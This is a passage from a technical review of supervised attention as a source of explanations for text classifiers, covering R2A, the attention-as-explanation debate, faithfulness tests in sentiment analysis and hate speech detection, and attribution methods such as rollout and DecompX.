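| Hotel service | 86.61 | 87.91 | 87.37 | 86.40 | 89.93 | 92.42 | 16.7% |

The comparison between R2A and raw highlights is the most informative because the classifiers share an architecture and a starting point. R2A is ahead by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Raw highlights helped less consistently, improving accuracy over labels alone in four tasks but slightly reducing it for beer palate and hotel service.

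The paper's abstract reports an average error reduction of over 15% on benchmark datasets, and later work repeats this figure, including *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025). However, the figure is the average for the three hotel tasks only (15.08%). The average is about 7% for the three beer tasks and about 11% across all six tasks. In slides for a talk, Bao and colleagues give a reduction of 27%, which matches the result for hotel cleanliness when the comparison is with raw highlights. The reduction is 15% when the comparison is with RA-CNN, the stronger baseline on that task.

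Bao and colleagues assume that highlighting a text roughly doubles the cost of labelling it, so 200 highlighted reviews would cost about as much as 400 labelled ones. A classifier trained without highlights needed 800 labelled reviews to match R2A on location, 1,900 on service and 3,100 on cleanliness. That is a large saving, but it leaves out the roughly 113,000 labelled beer reviews that R2A also needs, so the method saves money only for someone who already has a large labelled dataset in a related domain.

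### Which parts matter

Bao and colleagues removed L_wd and L_lm one at a time on the hotel tasks. For location, accuracy fell from 84.52% to 82.36% without L_wd and to 82.47% without L_lm, close to the 82.10% achieved with raw highlights. Accuracy fell by less than one point for cleanliness and less than 0.4 points for service, so aligning the two domains clearly mattered only for location.

They did not test R2A without the highlights in its input, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the annotators and how much from transferring attention from the beer reviews. The highlights do have some effect, since R2A produced a different pattern of attention each time it received the same hotel review with highlights for location, cleanliness and service in turn. For the cleanliness passage quoted earlier, it gave more weight to "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom".

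Attention can transfer to new tasks without any highlights. *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with two statistics for each word, how rare it is in general and how strongly it points to one class in the few labelled examples. An LSTM converts these into attention weights and learns from the errors of the classifier that uses them, not from another model's attention. With one labelled example per class, the method beat prototypical networks, a standard approach, by 20.0% on average across six datasets. Most of those tasks sort texts by topic, where rare words are often good clues, so the result doesn't establish what highlights contribute when classifying reviews.

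### What the weights explain

R2A's targets are more likely than raw highlights to reflect what a model uses. Human highlights record what persuaded a person, while the beer classifier learned its attention weights by reducing its own prediction errors and used those weights in its calculations.

Pruthi and colleagues found some evidence that learned attention carries information about a model's decisions. With 1,000 training examples, a BERT student agreed with its teacher on 91.5% of film reviews when it trained on the teacher's labels alone, and on 93.9% when it also trained to attend to the tokens the teacher attended to most. When LIME chose the tokens instead, agreement was 91.3%. The teacher's attention also helped a student that had no attention mechanism and learned to predict the highlighted tokens as a second task, which suggests that the benefit wasn't limited to students learning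 through attention. However, a student may benefit simply because the teacher attends to generally informative words, and the experiment doesn't test whether the student's attention explains its own predictions.

With R2A, the explanation is further removed from the original evidence. Its targets are one network's estimate of how another network would distribute its attention, and the hotel classifier only approximates them. A user would see the hotel classifier's attention, whose meaning depends on that classifier's own vectors. Starting from R2A's encoder should help the weights keep a similar meaning, but the encoder can change during further training.

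Bao and colleagues checked the attention numerically only by measuring its distance from the oracle's. On the hotel training reviews, the average cosine distance between human highlights and oracle attention was 0.52 to 0.59, depending on the task. R2A reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.31. Closeness to the oracle isn't evidence of faithfulness, because nobody had tested whether the oracle's attention was faithful either. Bao and colleagues did not test whether removing words changed the predictions. They aimed for accuracy, and Eilertsen and colleagues note that the study did not evaluate token-level explanations for sensitive applications.

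Unlike RA-CNN, the hotel classifier doesn't let us calculate contributions exactly. It applies attention to contextual vectors and passes their weighted average through a hidden layer, so its output isn't a simple sum of contributions from single words.

The cosine distance also constrains only loosely where the attention goes. Suppose the target for a 150-word review spreads its weight equally over ten words. If the classifier gives each of those words 3.6% of its attention and each of the other 140 words 0.46%, the cosine similarity is 0.9, and R2A's own loss would be the same as for a perfect match. An attention map would show the ten words almost eight times as bright as any other, although 64% of the attention is on the rest of the review.

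## Supervised attention that passed faithfulness tests in sentiment analysis

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) produced the strongest early evidence that supervision can make attention faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, they trained a classifier's attention on human highlights and then tested whether the attention pointed to the words that most affected the predictions. It usually did on one dataset, but on the other it did worse than random attention would, although supervision had made the classifier more accurate and its attention maps more convincing to people.

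They ran the experiment in the middle of a dispute about whether attention explains predictions at all.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with high attention weights are responsible for the output, which Bao and colleagues had assumed without testing. Wallace had relied on a similar assumption as a co-author of the RA-CNN paper. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the assumption holds, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction. Most of their experiments used a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, trained without highlights.

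They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. The gradient indicates how much a slight change to a word would alter the output if the attention weights stayed fixed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, both figures were around 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the LSTM had lowered the agreement by mixing information from other words into each word's vector.

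For the second check, they kept the trained model and its contextual vectors but changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, and found very different weights for many texts. In one negative review, the original attention was mostly on "waste", but the model gave the same prediction with the attention on "was". Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention off a few words in those records changed the prediction, probably because those words reveal the diagnosis.

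Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the encoder and classifier, but Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first set wrong.

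"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed other tests. In one, the model was retrained with equal weight on every word. For sorting news into world and business stories, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the attention weights on that task could have shown very little. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.888 when it learned its own. The LSTM's attention had therefore identified informative words. This does not establish faithfulness, because the words that help the second model need not be the ones that determined the LSTM's predictions.

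Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, close to the original's, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 when given its attention weights. They concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful, but that researchers looking for the one true explanation of a prediction should be cautious. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) likewise note that an attention map can change while the prediction stays the same, so training can make attention look acceptable without changing the basis of the prediction.

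The dispute remains open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. But the attention in the 2019 exchange was unsupervised, and Jain and Wallace named both hard selection and training on human rationales as promising remedies. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, lists the study by Zhong and colleagues among the attempts to turn attention into an explanation.

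### The task and the model

A news sentence can report several people's opinions of several things, whereas a film review usually gives its author's opinion of one film. Zhong and colleagues therefore classified the sentiment of a given source toward a given target. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator", the sentiment is positive and the highlight is "respect". The classifier receives the sentence with the source and target marked. In the easier version of the task, the source always has some attitude toward the target, and the classifier only has to classify it. In the harder version, it must also recognise pairs with no relation, such as the same pair in reverse, since the sentence doesn't say what the collaborator thinks of the speaker.

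They used an existing model for extracting relations from text. A bidirectional LSTM produces a contextual vector h_i for each word, and the attention layer scores it:

u_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_q h_last + W_s s_i + W_t t_i)

Here h_last is the LSTM's final state, s_i and t_i encode the word's distance from the source and the target, and v and the W matrices are learned. The label depends only on the resulting weighted average of the contextual vectors.

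The attention loss is again the KL divergence from a target spread evenly over the highlighted words, here multiplied by 0.3. Pairs with no relation have no highlight, but attention weights cannot all be zero, so Zhong and colleagues spread the target for these pairs evenly over the whole sentence.

They trained and tested on two datasets:

- **MPQA** (Multi-Perspective Question Answering) records positive, neutral and negative attitudes. Its highlights average more than four words, and examples include "has no greater desire than" and "rubbed their palms at length". Each training set had about 2,450 relations.
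- **GFBF** (GoodFor/BadFor) records whether one thing helps or harms another, which is close to sentiment but not the same. Its highlights average fewer than two words, and many are single verbs such as "worsen" or "diminish". Each training set had about 700 relations.

### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy for the easier version of the task and F-scores for the harder one, both in per cent. The dependency-path model is an LSTM that processes only the words on the grammatical path between source and target. The third model learns to predict the highlighted words as a second output, without direct supervision of its attention.

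| Model | MPQA, easier | MPQA, harder | GFBF, easier | GFBF, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-path model | 60.7 | 34.2 | 81.0 | 60.1 |
| Attention, labels only | 62.4 | 32.7 | 80.4 | 60.4 |
| Attention, highlights as second output | 63.0 | 34.9 | 85.1 | 61.4 |
| Attention, supervised | 68.7 | 37.6 | 88.7 | 65.4 |

Models trained with attention supervision scored 4.9 to 8.3 points higher than the model trained on labels only. On data held out from all of these experiments, the gains were 2.8 to 9.2 points. Both training sets are small, and Pruthi and colleagues also found that highlights helped more when examples were scarce.

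The model with supervised attention and the second-output model learned from the same highlights. Supervising attention was better by 2.7 to 5.7 points, even though Zhong and colleagues had tuned the second-output model more carefully. The highlights therefore helped more when they directly shaped the average from which the model computes its label.

### Finding the most influential word

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues first replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They treated the word with the largest fall as the most influential. They call this a method based on LIME, but it is closer to Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out test. Training had randomly replaced 6% of words with the same token, so the usual objection to removing words, that the altered text is unfamiliar to the model, has less force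 here.

They then measured how hard it would be to find the most influential word from the attention weights alone. "Probes needed" is the word's rank when a reader checks words from highest to lowest attention. "Mass needed" is the total attention on the words ranked above it. (Their printed formula adds 1 to this total, but the reported values do not include it.) For example, if five words have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the second is the most influential, probes needed is 2 and mass needed is 0.4. Lower is better on both measures, and random attention would give a mass needed of about 0.5.

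The GFBF highlights are short enough that the same measures can also test plausibility by using a highlighted word instead of the most influential word.

| Word to find (GFBF) | Probes, untrained attention | Probes, trained attention | Mass, untrained attention | Mass, trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, when the prediction was correct | 8.46 | 2.02 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Most influential, when the prediction was wrong | 8.71 | 2.68 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
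| Highlighted by annotators | 8.00 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

With just 100 highlights, the trained model already needed only 2.06 probes and a mass of 0.12 when its prediction was correct.

The untrained attention was worse than random, so it must have consistently favoured the wrong words. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", it focused on the target, "Medicare", while the trained attention focused on "hurt". Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of every source and target with learned placeholders, so the model never receives the word "Medicare". Any evidence of harm in the vector at that position must have come from other words through the LSTM. The untrained model may therefore well have used "hurt" too, through the vector for "Medicare". Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrent encoders.

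On MPQA, supervision did not make attention faithful. It took 16.98 probes and an attention mass of 0.688 to reach the most influential word, which was worse than random. Supervision may still have improved attention, but Zhong and colleagues give no matching figures for attention without supervision.

Most people nevertheless found the MPQA attention maps sensible. The MPQA highlights were too long for the plausibility version of the measures, so Zhong and colleagues paid online workers to compare trained and untrained attention on 200 examples that both models had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, workers called the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained in 18.0%, with the rest tied. The same supervision raised accuracy on MPQA by 6.3 points. Attention can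 therefore be unfaithful even when supervision has made it more convincing and the classifier more accurate, and a user could not detect the problem from either improvement.

### How far the positive result reaches

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long MPQA highlights caused the failure. In one sentence, annotators highlighted "dissatisfaction over", so the target gives "over" as much weight as "dissatisfaction", although the model may not need it. Highlight length can explain only part of the result. If attention ranked all the words of a four-word highlight first, and one of them was the most influential, a reader would need at most four probes to find it. The average was almost 17, which suggests that the most influential word was often outside the highlight, or that the attention had not learned to follow the highlights well. MPQA also has three classes instead of two and records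 attitudes instead of effects, so comparing the two datasets can't isolate the influence of highlight length. Zhong and colleagues expect the method to work best where a few words determine the label, and less well where the label depends on complex syntax.

The model's design also favours supervision because everything the classifier uses passes through one weighted average. Moving weight from "Medicare" to "hurt" therefore changes how much each word's vector contributes to the classifier's input. In a network with several attention layers, information can take other routes, and experiments on multi-layer transformers have produced contrary results.

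Even a single-layer LSTM mixes information across words, and an ordinary classification loss doesn't require the vector for "hurt" to keep much of the original word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) identifies this missing word-level objective as a likely reason for unfaithful attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes a related problem: an LSTM's vectors tend to be alike, with an average cosine similarity to their own mean of 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. When the vectors are similar, shifting weight from one to another barely changes their weighted average, which helps explain why shuffled attention so often gave the same prediction.

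Attention supervision may reduce this mixing. To give "hurt" a high score, the attention layer has to distinguish its vector from those of neighbouring words that were not highlighted. The loss therefore puts some pressure on the LSTM to keep words distinct. This would fit the GFBF figures, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how much information about each word its vector retained. Nguyen and colleagues supervised attention in a similar LSTM on three other datasets and raised its agreement with human highlights on all of them. They found that additional layers of mixing reduced agreement. They did not test faithfulness, so their results support the GFBF finding only on plausibility.

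Zhong and colleagues designed both the method and the faithfulness measures, which are lenient in some ways. They made the measures consider only the most influential word because Kendall's τ also counts the order of irrelevant words, a weakness that Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. But averages can hide a minority of very misleading attention maps. If attention put nearly all its weight on the most influential word in nine sentences out of ten, and ranked that word eleventh in the tenth, the averages would be 2.0 probes and a mass of about 0.10, almost exactly the reported figures for correct predictions. Users most need reliable attention when the prediction is wrong, and the trained attention was less reliable in those cases.

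Finding the most influential word also doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on it. Suppose masking "hurt" lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, and masking any one of six other words lowers it by 0.05. Attention that ranks "hurt" first gets a perfect score on both measures, although the six other words together could matter three times as much. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would help detect this, but Zhong and colleagues measured neither.

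## Supervised attention in hate speech detection

Zhong and colleagues got their encouraging result from a network with a single attention layer. BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and each head computes its own weights. Supervising BERT's attention has had mixed results in hate speech research. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of highlighted posts and supervised the attention in BERT's last layer, which made it agree less with the annotators. Eilertsen and colleagues (AAAI 2026) supervised one head and got far better agreement. They also call their explanations more faithful, but their measurements only partly support this.

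### From several annotators to one attention target

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three online workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named any community it targeted. The majority decided the label, and Mathew and colleagues dropped the 919 posts with three different labels. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of the roughly 23 tokens in a post.

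Annotators often disagreed about what to highlight. If we divide the tokens that two annotators both marked by the tokens that they marked between them, the average is 0.54. To get a single target, Mathew and colleagues compute the share m_i of annotators who highlighted each token and pass these shares through a softmax with a temperature τ:

q_i = exp(m_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j/τ)

Suppose two annotators highlight "utter vermin" in "those people are utter vermin" and a third highlights only "vermin". The shares of annotators who highlighted each word are (0, 0, 0, 2/3, 1). At τ = 1, the target is about (0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.25, 0.35), so the three unmarked words still get 39% of the weight. At τ = 0.2, "vermin" gets 0.83, "utter" gets 0.16, and the other three words get less than 0.02 in total.

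The temperature matters more in longer posts. If all the annotators highlight the same five tokens in a 23-token post, τ = 1 puts only 43% of the target on those tokens. A low temperature corrects this, but it also exaggerates small disagreements. One annotator did not highlight "utter", so at τ = 0.2 the word gets less than a fifth of the weight of "vermin". Mathew and colleagues tuned τ on validation data. For normal posts, which have no highlights, they gave every token the same weight, as Zhong and colleagues had done for pairs with no relation.

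### Supervising BERT's last layer

BERT adds a special classification token to the start of each text and computes the label from that token's final vector. In every layer, each head computes attention weights from the classification token to each token in the text. Mathew and colleagues trained these weights in the last layer with the cross-entropy −Σ_i q_i ln a_i, averaged over the supervised heads. This loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the target, so the two have the same gradients. They tried supervising one, six and all twelve heads. They also supervised a bidirectional recurrent network with one attention layer, which is close to the design of Zhong and colleagues.

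For both networks, they multiplied the attention loss by 100, the largest of the six values they tried. They chose this value because it gave the best classification, not because it gave the best explanations.

The equal weights for normal posts may have an unwanted effect in BERT. The last layer has to spread its attention evenly for a normal post and concentrate it for a hateful one, so the first eleven layers have to distinguish the two. The attention map could then reflect a classification that those layers have largely completed.

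### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues call their method Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). They count a token as highlighted if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights for that post marked it. The target r_i is then 1 for a highlighted token and 0 for any other, and the attention loss is the mean squared error:

L = L_class + α × (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − r_i)²

The main experiments use α = 10 and average results over five random seeds. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights, so normal posts don't need an invented target.

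The a_i are the attention weights from the classification token to the text in head 7 of layer 8. Numbering starts at zero, so this is the ninth layer, and three more follow it.

This loss cannot reach zero when a post has more than one highlighted token, because the target weight for each is 1 but the attention weights sum to 1. For a post of n tokens with k highlighted, the loss is lowest when each highlighted token has a weight of 1/k, which gives (k − 1)²/(kn). With five highlighted tokens out of 23, this minimum is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for equal attention on every token.

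The remaining error does no harm in itself. If A is the total attention on highlighted tokens, the squared errors add up to

k − 2A + Σ_i a_i²

and training can't change k. The second term rewards attention on highlighted tokens, and the third mildly discourages putting it all on a few of them. "Mildly" is the important word, since attention that sits entirely on one of the five tokens still has a loss of 0.17, better than equal attention. This fits the results: 93.7% of the tokens that SRA selected were in the human rationale, but it found only 57.9% of the rationale's tokens.

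*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint, also uses squared error but first rescales the scores in each post so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. Several tokens can then score close to 1 at once.

### What the comparison table shows

The table shows results for attention maps on HateXplain. "Overlap F1" is the IOU F1 defined earlier. Masked rationale prediction trains BERT to fill in missing highlights before it is trained to classify, and does not supervise attention directly. Eilertsen and colleagues made a few small errors when copying the first four rows from the earlier paper, so the table uses that paper's figures.

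| Model | Token F1 | Overlap F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, supervised attention | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised last layer | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
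| BERT, SRA | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

In the recurrent network, supervision clearly improved agreement with the annotators. It did not improve faithfulness: comprehensiveness hardly moved and sufficiency got slightly worse.

In BERT, supervising the last layer made all five scores worse. Mathew and colleagues report that a larger weight on the attention loss improved plausibility and sufficiency and reduced comprehensiveness. Since they used the largest weight they had tried, weaker supervision must have left BERT's attention even further from the highlights. They don't explain why. The words LIME picked out scored better on comprehensiveness with supervision than without (0.500 against 0.436), so the supervised model may have learned to depend more on a few words while its attention map became less accurate at identifying them.

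SRA's overlap F1 of 0.539 is 2.4 times the previous best, from the recurrent network. Some of that lead may come from how the two papers chose tokens. Mathew and colleagues always took the five tokens with the most attention, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues don't report how many they took or what threshold they used. AUPRC depends only on how the weights rank the tokens, and on that measure SRA scored slightly below BERT trained on labels only. But supervision did change the head that SRA displays, which had an overlap F1 of 0.019 and a token F1 of 0.122 without it.

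The case for SRA's greater faithfulness depends on its sufficiency score of −0.013, the best of the six. This score means that the model was, on average, slightly more confident when it received only the selected words instead of the full post. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the post had been a distraction.

SRA has the lowest comprehensiveness score of the four BERT models. It scores 0.030 below BERT trained on labels only, but its own standard deviation over five runs is 0.019, so the difference may be noise. It may also reflect the number of tokens removed. If SRA selected fewer than five per post, removing them would change the prediction less, and its sufficiency score would be more impressive. Either way, comprehensiveness does not support the claim. Eilertsen and colleagues take the score as a sign that the model uses the wider context as well as the highlighted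 words.

The most useful comparison would be between SRA and the same set-up with α = 0. The paper trained that version but reports only its classification performance, fairness and agreement with annotators, so it is unknown whether supervision made this head's attention more or less faithful.

They also tested SRA on 7,000 Portuguese comments from Instagram, using a Portuguese version of BERT. SRA scored 0.454 on comprehensiveness. For the same pretrained model without attention supervision, LIME scored 0.909 and SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution from predictions on many partial versions of the text, scored 0.846. SRA again did better on sufficiency, with −0.036 against 0.024 for LIME and 0.022 for SHAP. The classifiers were separate and the number of removed tokens may have differed, but the large gap in comprehensiveness suggests that words outside SRA's selection often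 supported the prediction. In the preprint on rationale learning, attention likewise agreed best with the HateXplain annotators, but removing the words chosen by the attribution method Integrated Gradients reduced the model's confidence most.

### What one supervised head leaves free

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the words that a map selects, not whether the head that produced the map contributed to the prediction. A separate program trained to predict human highlights would get the same scores if it chose the same words.

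In a BERT layer, the twelve heads jointly update the classification token's vector. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update is

h_new = h + Σ_k W_k Σ_j a_j^(k) v_j^(k)

where a_j^(k) is the weight that head k gives to token j, v_j^(k) is that head's version of the token's vector, and W_k is a learned matrix that determines what the head adds to the result. SRA supervises the weights in one of these twelve terms. Training could shrink W_k for that head almost to zero, and the attention loss would not change at all. The map would still match the annotators, but the head would contribute almost nothing to the label.

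The other eleven heads in the layer and the 36 heads in the next three layers can still take information from any word. The old vector h also carries over information from the first eight layers. Even the supervised head averages contextual vectors, which already contain information from other words.

Eilertsen and colleagues did not test directly whether BERT uses this freedom, by switching off the supervised head to see whether predictions changed, but some of their other results provide indirect evidence. They repeated the training with each of the twelve heads in layer 8, and overlap F1 was always between 0.528 and 0.551. Supervising the average of all the heads in a layer worked about equally well in every layer from 6 to 11. They conclude that the method is robust, which is true of its agreement with annotators. But if almost any head can learn to reproduce the highlights, the match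 is weak evidence of what that head does for the classifier.

The experiments on α suggest the same thing. As α rose from 0 to 100, the correlation between attention and highlights rose from −0.08 to 0.65, and it had already reached 0.48 at α = 0.05. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. We would expect this result if the predictions ignored the supervised head, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a classifier can reach the same accuracy in a different way.

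One SRA example is harder to reconcile with the idea that the attention map explains the label. The post uses a slur in a friendly way and is labeled normal in the dataset. SRA's head put 99% of its attention on the two pieces of the slur, yet the model correctly classified the post as normal. A moderator who saw only the map would probably guess the opposite. The friendly context must have reached the classifier through the slur's contextual vectors or through other parts of the network, and the map shows neither route.

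Another example suggests that training on highlights can affect predictions. Annotators had labelled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech. The model gave that label a probability of 7% without attention supervision and 39% with it, but chose "offensive" both times. The change could have come through the supervised head or the layers below it, which the attention loss also trains.

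### Classification and fairness

Supervising attention had little effect on accuracy. SRA classified 69.6% of posts correctly, compared with 69.0% for BERT trained only on labels and 69.8% for BERT with a supervised last layer.

Eilertsen and colleagues also asked two researchers to review posts that SRA had apparently misclassified. The researchers judged 335 of the dataset's labels to be problematic, and removing those posts raised macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. The labels may well be unreliable, but the researchers reviewed only SRA's apparent mistakes, and removing some of a model's mistakes always improves its score.

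Both studies measured fairness by how well a model separates toxic posts (hateful or offensive) from normal ones when some of them mention a targeted community. A model that treats every mention of a community as a sign of hate scores badly. Supervising attention in the last layer raised all three of BERT's fairness scores, most clearly when all the posts mentioned the community (from 0.762 to 0.807). In the recurrent network, two scores rose and one fell.

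SRA did worse than BERT with a supervised last layer on two of the three scores, but better at recognising toxic posts that mention a community (0.835 against 0.763). Eilertsen and colleagues credit the highlights for this, but their model already scored 0.817 with α = 0, so most of the advantage came from other differences between the two set-ups.

### The same idea in evidence retrieval

Francielle Vargas, who worked on SRA, has since applied attention supervision to retrievers, which find passages for a language model to use in its answers. In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on clinical trial reports in which experts had marked the evidence. They averaged the classification token's attention over all the heads in the last layer and penalised its KL divergence from the marked evidence, with nouns and verbs counting more than words like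 "the". The stronger of two settings improved sufficiency from 0.207 to 0.094, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.106 to 0.111 and token F1 from 0.524 to 0.528. Retrieval got slightly worse, with the share of relevant passages ranked first falling from 20.2% to 17.5%. The formula may explain why agreement barely changed. It applies a softmax to weights that already lie between 0 and 1, so no token can end up with more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and the result can't closely match a target that gives unmarked words no weight. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and it didn't test whether a language model gives better answers with the retrieved passages. Language models rated the passages for factual relevance, but only for the original retriever and a version trained without the attention loss.

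## Whether supervised attention changes what the classifier relies on

In the hate speech experiments, almost any attention head in BERT's ninth layer could learn to match human highlights, but a match doesn't show that the classifier bases its labels on the highlighted words. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) trained a sentiment classifier's attention on highlights and then examined the classifier with attribution methods not used in training. Supervising the top layer's attention brought that attention much closer to the highlights but barely changed the results of most of those methods. Supervising a measure that covers every layer did change their results, but only when training forced the loss close to its minimum, and the classifier became less accurate.

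Attribution methods use different ways to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. If training makes a classifier rely more on highlighted words such as "Wonderfully funny", several methods should give those words higher scores. If the scores rise only under the method whose scores were supervised, the classifier has probably satisfied the loss without relying more on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss and point out that earlier studies had mostly checked the supervised method itself.

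### Local and global attribution methods

A local attribution method describes a single layer, while a global method is meant to trace the output back through the whole network to the original words. Their results can differ a lot in a transformer, because only the first layer attends to the words themselves and every later layer attends to contextual vectors.

The study's only local method is top-layer attention, which takes the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to each token and averages them over the heads.

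Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, is a global method that uses the attention weights of all the layers. In each layer, a residual connection adds the token's old vector to the result of attention. To allow for this, rollout averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, then multiplies the layers together:

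R = (½A_L + ½I) × … × (½A_1 + ½I)

Suppose the top layer of a two-layer network puts all of the classification token's attention on "funny". In the first layer, the position of "funny" puts all of its attention on "despite", and the classification token attends only to itself. Top-layer attention gives "funny" a score of 1 and "despite" a score of 0. Rollout gives them 0.25 each, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the classification token.

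Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They scored each word's importance by replacing the words in turn with an "unknown word" token. The attention weights had an average rank correlation with these scores of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last. Rollout to the last layer had a correlation of 0.71.

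The other three methods are also global:

- Input-times-gradient multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the predicted label's score. This estimates the token's contribution as if the model were linear around that input.
- ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, multiplies layers together as rollout does, but replaces the attention weights with better estimates of each token's contribution. Within a layer, each token adds one vector to the output, and ALTI gives more credit to tokens whose vectors lie closer to that output. It stops before the final classifier.
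- DecompX, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, splits every token's vector into parts that come from different input words and carries these parts through all the layers.

DecompX writes the vector of token i as x_i = Σ_k x_{i←k}, where x_{i←k} is the part that comes from input word k. Rollout and ALTI reduce each part to a single number before moving to the next layer, which loses information. DecompX can also carry the parts through the classification head, the final layers that turn the classification token's vector into a score for each label. The parts then add up to the score, and their signs show which words counted for the label and which against it. Ferreira and colleagues ignored the signs, so their results show only how much each word mattered.

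### The experiment

The classifier was BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer for long texts, trained on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. The highlights are partly artificial because a heuristic from Carton and colleagues derives each sentence's highlight from annotators' sentiment labels for its phrases.

The training loss has the usual form, L_class + λ L_expl, where L_expl is the average absolute difference between the tokens' scores and their targets. For top-layer attention and rollout, the target divides the weight equally among the highlighted tokens. For input-times-gradient, the target is 1 for each highlighted token and 0 for the others. Ferreira and colleagues trained separate classifiers with each of these three methods, and ran each version 15 times with different random seeds. ALTI and DecompX need too much time and memory for training,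 so they served only as checks.

They measured agreement with the highlights using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), whereas other studies used AUPRC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted token scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. As a percentage, 100 is perfect and 50 is expected from random scores.

The out-of-domain data were full-length film reviews from IMDB and Zaidan's dataset, Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses. Zaidan's reviews already had highlights. For Yelp, the researchers highlighted five reviews by hand, gave these as examples to the language model Llama 3 8B, and corrected its highlights for another 50.

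### What changed after joint training

Each row of the table is a way of training the classifier, and each column is an attribution method applied to the trained classifier. The values are average AUCs on the SST-2 development set. "Joint" means ordinary training on the sum of the two losses, and "constrained" means a stricter procedure, explained below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX, with head | DecompX, without head |
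|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
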